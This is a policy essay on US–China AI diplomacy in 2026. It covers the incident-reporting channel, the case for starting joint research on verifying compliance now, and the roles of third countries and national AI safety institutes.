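The US and Chinese governments have held several rounds of talks on AI in 2026, but neither has announced that verification is on the agenda. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that they agreed to launch an official dialogue at a summit in Beijing in May. The first session took place in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US trade representative said that chip export controls were not part of the proposed AI discussions, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

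When Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue by November. Before their November meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or how they would apply.

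Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

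The incident channel is the part of these talks most likely to help with verification. To use it, the governments have to define an incident, decide who answers a message and obtain prompt reports from their companies. They would also need all of this to deal with an alarm from a network tap. Delo notes that no US federal law currently requires developers to report safety incidents, and that leading companies in both countries don't give their governments the information needed to use the channel.

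Few people expect a treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* estimates that it would take at least one to two years to produce a flexible set of arrangements, which might include technical channels between expert bodies.

### Whether to begin joint research now

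Slow diplomacy gives engineers time to build the tools, and they may need all of it. Harack and colleagues estimate that the work would take five years of serious effort, so governments that waited for a treaty before starting the research would have no tools to enforce it. Amodo, which has a commercial interest, argues for building the technology now so that the United States and China could pace AI development without naively trusting each other. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* calls for government technical experts to conduct the talks, and cites Cold War cooperation on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection.

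The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that some of the pressure to race may ease if each country knows more about the other's safety practices. Former US officials make a less neutral case for talks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), valuing them for what Washington can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, which gives them good reason to send guarded delegates with little to share.

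American sceptics worry about what China would gain. Harding and Smith (2026), in *The Trump–Xi Summit*, accept limited cooperation if it serves US interests and doesn't weaken national security. In *Potential Topics for the Washington Summit* (2026), the Heritage Foundation proposes judging summits partly by whether China carries out its earlier commitments. Both papers discuss relations with China in general, but the same reasoning would mean delaying joint research until China has a record of keeping its promises. BISI, in *Symbolism over Substance*, expects fear of technology theft to limit any AI deal to subjects such as safety and guardrails.

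The risk of technology transfer depends on the tool. Two countries could design a power meter together and learn almost nothing about each other's models. Work on a secure processor would reveal much more about chip design, and export controls might forbid it anyway. Waiting for a record of compliance works better for trade than for AI. Anyone can count shipments of soybeans, but nobody can check whether a country kept to a limit on training without the tools the research is meant to produce.

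The risk that joint work gives cover to a violator is harder to dismiss. A state could send engineers to joint meetings for years and cite the meetings as proof of good faith while secretly training a prohibited model. Its engineers would also learn the tool's blind spots, just as a developer's engineers would. Each state should therefore keep some checks to itself, such as its intelligence work and its choice of buildings to inspect. Neither should treat the other's participation in the research as evidence of compliance.

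Some American proposals, such as *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, call for speeding up verification technology and also extending the US lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. These aims may conflict. War on the Rocks points out that a state expecting a decisive and lasting lead has no incentive to accept monitoring, even if the trailing state would welcome the warning that monitoring provides. A larger American lead might therefore make the United States less willing to make an agreement, even if it made China more willing.

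### Third countries and national institutes

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need other countries' help, because they host chips and cloud services that either side could use. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. If a treaty covered only sites in the United States and China, rented computers in other countries would be an obvious place for undeclared training.

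Third countries could also supply neutral staff and premises. Singapore and Britain have the most relevant experience. Bucknall and colleagues note that an international network of AI safety institutes used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot in a joint testing exercise, although each tool came from one country. Britain could use its G20 presidency and its proposed Manchester Compact to offer this help, but Beijing might see the British institute as part of the American side because it works closely with American developers. Singapore may look more neutral. Yet Washington could put pressure on any host that depended on American chips, and Beijing could do the same to one that depended on Chinese trade.

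National institutes could handle the technical contacts, but they lack authority over companies. China's counterpart to the foreign institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls it a pivotal development for the country's governance of frontier AI. Asia Society counts it among several emerging technical networks and says Beijing still has no body with clear authority to assess frontier risks. According to Delo, many of China's best specialists work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. CAISI, the American centre, also depends on developers' consent. Engineers from the two sides could therefore agree that a tool works and still be unable to install it in a data centre.

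The two states could begin with a shared international research cluster, which would need no company's permission. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that such a cluster could include verification tools as a proof of concept. If a third country hosted one with older chips and only public models, both states could send their own engineers to install the taps and meters, and red teams to try to defeat them.
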